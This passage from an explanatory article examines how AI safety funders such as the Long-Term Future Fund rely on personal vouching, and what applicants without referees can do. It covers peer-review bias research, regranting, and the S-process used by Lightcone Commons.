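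Both grants went ahead, so a disclosed friendship doesn't necessarily rule out funding. A funder that discovers an undisclosed one has reason to discount the reference and to wonder what else was left out. An applicant whose best referee is a friend, flatmate or business partner should say so in a sentence and offer a second referee with no such tie, much as the fund did for Lynn.

### Applying without a referee

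In October 2019, a reader of the LTFF's latest grants named five people whose online writing on AI safety made them seem worth funding, including John Wentworth and someone who posts as Grue_Slinky. Grue_Slinky replied that the fund had already turned down one application from them. Grue_Slinky had put little effort into it, didn't much need the money and said so, and gave no references because they knew few people in the research community. They were about to apply again, this time seriously and with public posts to show, but still without references.

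A fund manager told the same reader that active online contributors were the applicants who excited them most, and that few applied. Habryka's list of the 15 grantees in the next round includes Wentworth but not Grue_Slinky. The LTFF didn't publish its reasons for rejecting people, and Grue_Slinky may have withdrawn or never sent the application, so it's unclear whether the missing references mattered.

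Wentworth had more than his posts to support his application. He had attended MIRI's summer fellows programme, where he proposed research directions that excited its researchers, and several alignment researchers had given him strong testimonials. But Habryka also listed the response to Wentworth's posts on the AI Alignment Forum among the main reasons for the $30,000 grant. The other four people the fund supported that round to do AI research or retrain for it all had a testimonial or referral. The fund did make grants on a public record alone. Elizabeth Van Nostrand received $19,000 for a project on how to become competent in unfamiliar fields, and Habryka's explanation cites her years of online writing and research for clients but no testimonial.

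Grue_Slinky may also have defined a referee too narrowly. They said they hadn't dealt with any "high-status researchers" enough to ask one. Yet people had argued in detail with their post about the assumptions alignment researchers make about human preferences, and one of those people might have been able to give a funder a limited but honest reference by discussing the post's strengths and weaknesses.

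Applicants can also get advice by sharing work publicly before they have an application to write. On the forum LessWrong, Grue_Slinky posted several half-formed research ideas as separate comments and asked readers to vote on which were worth pursuing. Readers could also vote that most of the ideas didn't look fruitful, which Grue_Slinky would mostly take as a sign to work on somebody else's problem instead. Votes are weak evidence of quality, but a poll like this takes readers a minute and may attract a reply from someone who knows the subject.

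A mentor isn't essential either. In the Long-Term Future Fund's December 2020 session, Gleave defended his doubts about working alone, and a participant replied that the founders of the existing AI safety organisations had had no AI safety mentors. Their example shows that people can succeed without one, but not how many tried and failed. An applicant without a mentor should explain who will notice if the project stalls, and could commit to publishing a progress report each month.

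Applicants could also ask for less, such as housing instead of a salary. CEEALAR, formerly the EA Hotel, houses people in Blackpool, England, while they study or work on projects. A commenter on *Celebrating 2023: 10 Successes from the Past Year at CEEALAR* argued that people without past achievements often can't get grants, and need food, housing and company more than a salary. CEEALAR says its application takes 30 to 60 minutes and that it usually replies within two weeks, though it sometimes waits until eight weeks before arrival to put together a suitable group. People who can pay may stay for at least £30 a night, or £1,260 for the initial maximum of six weeks.

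A stay also puts an applicant among people who may later be able to describe their work. One former resident quoted on CEEALAR's *Our Alumni* page won "a pretty big grant" that they heard about only because everyone there was applying. Anyone who later uses a fellow resident as a referee should mention the connection. Grue_Slinky's post *$100 Prize to Best Argument Against Donating to the EA Hotel* is a good example of such disclosure. It opens by saying that Grue_Slinky had booked a stay and that the hotel's organisers had reviewed the text.

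A small first grant can then produce the evidence for a larger one. Gleave said a funded period of independent work can make a risky candidate safer to hire, because they finish with a more substantial portfolio. Collman's $10,000 project led to a renewal a year later, although Gleave said the Long-Term Future Fund's bar for renewals tended to be higher. Alexander Turner had received three grants of about $30,000 each before the fund approved $220,000.

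Someone reapplying after a rejection should say near the top what has changed, such as a replication they have finished or a researcher who has since read it and agreed to take a call. Resubmitting the same plan with a more famous mentor or referee gives the funder little new to judge.

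## Does reliance on vouching shut outsiders out, and what could replace it?

Reliance on vouching probably shuts some outsiders out, but no AI safety funder has published figures showing how many. The best evidence that the LTFF favoured familiar applicants comes from one of its former managers, and studies of science funding have found similar favouritism at much larger institutions. One of those studies also found that reviewers are better judges of work close to their own, so a funder that ignored personal knowledge would lose useful information.

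### Short of time, evaluators turn to people they know

Critics argue that busy evaluators rely on people they know, who mostly know applicants from the same cities and programmes. An equally able stranger is therefore less likely to get a grant, and each grant gives an insider more finished work to show in the next application.

LTFF managers were short of time. In Zhang's September 2023 Q&A, a manager put the fund's staffing at about 1.5 full-time equivalents. Assuming a full-time year of 1,800 hours, that is roughly three hours for each of the 878 applications the fund received in the year to March 2023, including time spent on fundraising and correspondence. Three hours is enough to read a proposal and write to a colleague about the applicant, but rarely enough to understand an unfamiliar line of research.

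According to the former manager who commented under *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, this made known applicants "much more likely to be funded". The fund easily found effective altruists and rationalists (an overlapping community interested in clear reasoning) to support, but often missed promising people from elsewhere. The commenter left because of other commitments, and didn't return partly because they had become sceptical of moving money mainly within existing social circles with little supervision.

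Criticism from someone who helped run the system deserves some weight. But the comment includes no acceptance rates, and known applicants may also have been stronger on average, since managers get to know some people through their good work.

Evaluators can also favour acquaintances to save time rather than to help friends. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been choosing people for a new research team, described this problem in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published by Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. When a stranger applies, Altair's reaction is "Well, now I have to vet you". If vetting a stranger takes six hours and vetting an acquaintance takes two, an evaluator with 12 hours can assess two strangers or six acquaintances.

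ACX Grants, a programme run by the blog Astral Codex Ten, funded 42 of 654 applications in 2025. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) explains that some good ideas were rejected because the evaluators couldn't examine them in enough depth to feel comfortable funding them. An applicant whom the evaluator already trusts is less likely to be rejected for this reason.

### Who applies

In the same Q&A, an LTFF manager took a quick look at how the people behind "the top 200 or so applications" had heard of the fund. The manager estimated that 50 to 60 per cent had heard of it through the effective altruism community, including its forum, local groups, events and personal connections. Another 10 to 15 per cent came through AI safety and effective altruism programmes, and 5 to 10 per cent through recommendations from experienced members. Under 5 per cent had found the fund by searching online.

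These figures show how people came to apply, but they are weak evidence of how managers treated them afterwards. If the rejected applicants had heard of the fund in the same ways, the managers may have had no preference for community members. And if "top" means highest-rated, the managers' preferences helped determine who was in the sample.

A manager gave a similar answer when asked why the LTFF had funded so few projects from developing countries. The fund hadn't received many relevant applications from outside the English-speaking world and Western Europe, and the manager wanted more. The shortage is a reasonable reply to a charge of biased scoring, but it is partly a result of the same networks, because people mostly hear about the fund through a community that is small in those places. Another manager wanted more ways into alignment outside effective altruism and the rationality community,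 because both put off some academics who might otherwise contribute.

Strong references don't help if a funder can't send money to the applicant's country. Lightcone Commons accepts applications from any country, but its *Apply* page warns that sending money to Russia or India is close to impossible. In a comment on Habryka's launch post, a reader in India suggested paying researchers there for services under a contract, which might avoid the rules on charitable grants. Habryka promised to look into it.

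Applying to several funders helps less if they all rely on the same signals. *Issues with centralised grantmaking*, a post from 2022, lists three: whether someone in the grantmaker's network can vouch for the applicant, whether the applicant has an impressive background, and whether their plan fits the grantmaker's own ideas about how to do good. The post compares funders to antivirus programs. A second program that catches the same 90 per cent of viruses as the first adds nothing, but if the two programs' errors are unrelated, the second catches nine-tenths of what the first missed, bringing the total to 99 per cent.

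The LTFF and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) seem to have been only partly independent. The former LTFF manager thought the fund relied on Open Philanthropy's opinion of people and organisations, whereas Zhang reported giving it little weight in evaluations. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker estimated that only about 10 per cent of the LTFF's higher-rated applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy's programmes, which would mean that most got no second opinion from the field's largest funder.

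### How a small advantage can grow

Donors often wait to see whether someone else will pay first, a habit that *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* calls "donor-chicken". Lightcone Commons explains that a donor who goes last may find the cost already covered, and can then spend the money on something only they care about. Newcomers complain that each funder asks why the others haven't already supported them. A funder who is friends with an applicant can end this stalemate by giving first, but an applicant who is a stranger to the funders may have nobody to do so.

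A first grant pays for work that makes the next one easier to get. Alexander Turner needed endorsements for his first LTFF grant, but by 2023 his results mattered far more. An outsider could benefit in the same way from one small grant, so a mistaken rejection probably does the most damage on a first application.

*The Cost of a Closed Loop*, a pseudonymous post from 2026, describes what this can feel like. Its author designs AI products and wanted to work where AI safety meets animal welfare. One organisation rejected the author three times in nine months, yet its fundraising material featured a product the author had built. People with comparable backgrounds who had entered the field at the same time were becoming facilitators and mentors. The author eventually won an award from outside the movement to fund another project.

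The post gives only the author's account and mostly concerns fellowships, courses and jobs. Without seeing the competing applications, readers can't tell whether the rejections were unfair. One programme reversed its decision after the author asked for feedback, which suggests at least that rejection was a close call or a mistake.

The author also suspects that referrals favour men, and found only two women among the 31 technical employees at another AI safety organisation. The post puts the effective altruism movement at 71 per cent male, so a team with the same mix would include about nine women. But the post has no data on the applicants for those jobs, who may have been more heavily male than the movement.

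### Favouritism or better information?

To separate favouritism from useful knowledge, researchers need scores for both successful and unsuccessful applicants, plus an independent measure of quality. They have obtained such data from public science funders.

*Nepotism and Sexism in Peer-Review* (Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold, 1997) compared reviewers' scores with publication records for 114 people who applied to the Swedish Medical Research Council for postdoctoral fellowships in 1995. Applicants with a tie to a committee member scored about 0.2 points higher for competence, on a scale from 0 to 4, than equally productive applicants without one. To make up the difference, an unconnected applicant needed roughly three extra papers in *Nature* or *Science*. The council didn't allow committee members to score applicants they were connected with, so the advantage came from the other members'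 scores.

Women were at a similar disadvantage in that round. Ulf Sandström and Martin Hällsten repeated the analysis on later Swedish applications in *Persistent Nepotism in Peer-Review* (2008) and found that women scored about 10 per cent higher than comparable men. But applicants with a tie to a reviewer still scored about 15 per cent higher than those without one. Neither study completely rules out an innocent explanation, because committee members may know of strengths that an applicant's publication list doesn't show.

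In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), Danielle Li tested that explanation on about 100,000 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Li counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's earlier work. Review committees had permanent and temporary members, and the permanent ones had more influence. Li compared applicants who had the same number of related reviewers but different numbers of permanent members among them. These applicants should be about equally good, so any difference in their success reflects the influence of the reviewers who knew their work. Li estimated the quality of proposals, including rejected ones, from citations to papers that the applicants published soon afterward on the same subject.

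There was some favouritism. For proposals of the same quality, each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by about 2 per cent (not percentage points). But related reviewers were better at telling strong proposals from weak ones. Li concluded that the benefit of their expertise at least made up for the harm from their bias, and that a funder insisting on impartial reviewers might choose worse projects.

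Li's result supports asking a specialist who has used the applicant's research, even if that specialist is likely to be somewhat generous. It offers much less evidence about personal acquaintance, because a reviewer can cite someone they have never met. Preferring an applicant because a colleague once shared an office with them is closer to the Swedish cases. NIH committees also brought several specialists together, whereas at the LTFF the chair was often the only check on one manager's personal preference.

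### More time and better evidence

The former LTFF manager wanted the fund to hire people with more time, even if they had less expertise. Bergal had tried something similar and became less keen on it, because evaluators she considered weaker sometimes wanted to reject grants she thought were very good, or missed serious drawbacks. She couldn't tell from their summaries when this had happened, so she felt she had to read the full applications herself, which slowed everything down.

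A commenter suggested a compromise in which junior evaluators would learn to spot potential harms and approve low-risk grants alone, while a senior colleague would check only the risky ones. This would suit small stipends for study. But a junior evaluator could still reject a good applicant they don't know, so the senior colleague would also need to check a sample of rejections.

In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Parikh raises a different objection to full-time grantmaking, arguing that people who only make grants have too little contact with the work itself and struggle to develop conviction about ideas that others overlook or consider "low status". If so, full-time staff might be fairer to unknown applicants with conventional plans but no better at recognising the merit of unusual plans. TAIF will provide some evidence, because it has a full-time head and was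 hiring a second grantmaker at launch.

Parikh also wanted the new fund to let people apply at any time "without needing an introduction", as the LTFF had. An open form lets strangers ask for money, but it gives the evaluator no more reason to believe what they have written.

A work sample, such as a replication with public code, gives an evaluator something to check without contacting a referee. But checking it takes expertise and perhaps several hours, and applicants who can't afford to work unpaid will have less to show. Fluent writing is no longer good evidence of ability, because AI can produce it. Evaluators on Lightcone Commons see a score from Pangram, a tool for detecting text written by AI. Evidence of how a person works, such as dated drafts or a short call about a failed experiment, is harder to fake.

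A trial grant pays an applicant to produce a sample of their work. With $100,000, a funder could support two people for six months at $50,000 each, or give ten people $5,000 each for a few weeks and use the remaining $50,000 to support the best of them. The second option gives eight more people a chance but leaves money for only one full grant. Each payment also has a fixed cost. One manager recalled, though unsure of the exact figure, that the organisation handling the LTFF's payments preferred not to make grants below about $2,000. Trials should also allow part-time work, because someone with a full-time job or a visa tied to an employer may not be able to take a few weeks off.

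### More people choosing

A funder could address shared blind spots by recruiting evaluators from different countries and academic backgrounds, as a commenter on *Issues with centralised grantmaking* proposed. Li's findings suggest adding these people to the existing specialists, because replacing the specialists would lose useful knowledge. The larger group would need more training and would disagree more. Another commenter argued that difficult grants depend on private information, which a few close colleagues can share more easily than a hundred people.

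Regranting goes further by giving individuals their own budgets and letting them choose what to fund. Manifund lists grants its regrantors made in 2025 and 2026, ranging from $5,000 for an alignment seminar to $100,000 for Apart Research, which trains researchers. An applicant needs to convince only one regrantor, and a regrantor from an unusual background may know people that fund managers have never heard of.

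But regrantors have no duty to read applications. Bergal considered turning the LTFF into a group of regrantors, which would have been easier to sustain, but expected it to miss many of the good grants that came in through the application form. That would leave people who know no regrantors worse off. The 2022 post favoured the regranting programme of the FTX Future Fund, which closed later that year, but raised the concern that its way of choosing regrantors would reproduce the existing grantmakers' biases.

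Letting more people make grants alone also increases the chance that one of them will fund something harmful that everyone else would refuse, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. This is a serious objection in biosecurity but a weak one for a stipend to study machine learning.

There is little evidence on whether regranting produces better grants. Zhang thought the LTFF had achieved more per dollar than the Future Fund, including its regranting programme, but Zhang worked for the LTFF and acknowledged that the Future Fund had been trying to spend a lot of money quickly.

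### How the S-process works

Lightcone Commons uses the S-process, a method developed for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mostly supports work on risks from advanced AI. A 2025 round recommended $34.33 million in grants, according to SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

On Lightcone Commons, staff first read every application, rate it from one to five stars and tag its subject. Evaluators then choose which applications to read, rank projects by priority and decide how much each should receive before the next dollar would do more good elsewhere. They can publish their reasons and argue with each other.

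Funders do the same for evaluators. A funder might follow one evaluator's recommendations until they are no better than a second evaluator's, then divide further money between the two. Funders can also pick projects themselves. The software combines all these choices and shows where the money would go. Funders can adjust their choices until everyone approves the result. They then have two months to pay.

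When two evaluators want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to the money each is directing. Here is an example with invented numbers, for an applicant seeking a research stipend:

| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B | Applicant receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money directed in the round | $200,000 | $100,000 | |
| Most they would give this applicant | $30,000 | $45,000 | |
| Share of the first $30,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 |
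| Share of the next $15,000 | $0 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Total | $20,000 | $25,000 | $45,000 |

If A had never heard of the applicant and offered nothing, B could still pay the full $45,000. Nobody can veto the grant or block it by lowering an average score. At the LTFF, scores of 5, 1 and 1 averaged 2.33, below the 2023 bar of 2.9, although the managers could make an exception if a colleague was enthusiastic. An unusual applicant therefore has a better chance under the S-process, provided one evaluator with enough money reads the application and likes it.

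### Whose trust counts now

The S-process moves much of the personal trust to an earlier stage, when funders choose evaluators. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka tells funders that they can decide in as little as two or three hours if they bring their own evaluator. He says that funders who don't already trust any of the evaluators should allow about ten hours to read the evaluators' arguments. Each evaluator is either selected by Habryka or brought in by a funder.

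At launch, the platform named seven confirmed evaluators for the first round. Habryka and Parikh had both managed the LTFF, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares came from MIRI, and Elizabeth Van Nostrand had received an LTFF grant. The other two were Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, and Yafah Edelman of the research organisation Epoch AI. This is a small circle, even if its members disagree about a great deal, and an applicant unknown to the LTFF could easily be unknown to most of them. Funders can widen the circle by bringing in evaluators from elsewhere.

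The rules also allow applications from strangers to go unread. In SFF rounds, at least one evaluator had to investigate each application. Lightcone Commons dropped that requirement so that evaluators could stick to subjects they know, which should improve their judgement. The staff's star ratings may therefore decide which unknown applicants get a closer look. One reader asked Habryka whether this screening would direct money according to the staff's own criteria. Evaluators can also recommend people who never applied, which only helps people an evaluator already knows about.

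Evaluators have little financial reason to look for unknown individuals. They receive 2 per cent of the money they direct, so an evaluator earns $20,000 from either fifty $20,000 stipends or a single $1 million grant, but the stipends take far more reading. A funder who wants to support newcomers could pay evaluators for each unfamiliar applicant they investigate.

The platform's "direct grantors", who have a budget for immediate grants, have a better incentive to take risks. If one gives a stranger $10,000 and the next round allocates money to the same project, the $10,000 goes back into the grantor's budget and can be used to back somebody else. But funders invite the grantors, so this too depends on who knows whom.

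Applicants may respond by trying to get to know the evaluators. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz worries that the platform could damage the evaluators' "epistemic environment", meaning the quality of the information and opinions that reach them. He hadn't seen this happen at SFF, which he thought was unusually good at shutting out people who tried to game the process.

Lightcone Commons has published a report on its first round of grants. A list of winners can show whether unfamiliar people got money, but not how many equally good ones went unread. To measure that, the platform would need to record whether an evaluator already knew each applicant and have someone who knew none of the applicants rate the applications. It could then compare acceptance rates for known and unknown applicants with similar ratings.

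TAIF could collect the same information. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* promises a first quarterly report before the end of 2026 and regular breakdowns of grants by subject, size and estimated impact. If TAIF also reported separate acceptance rates for applicants its staff already knew and those they didn't, the field would have its first direct measure of how much familiarity helps.
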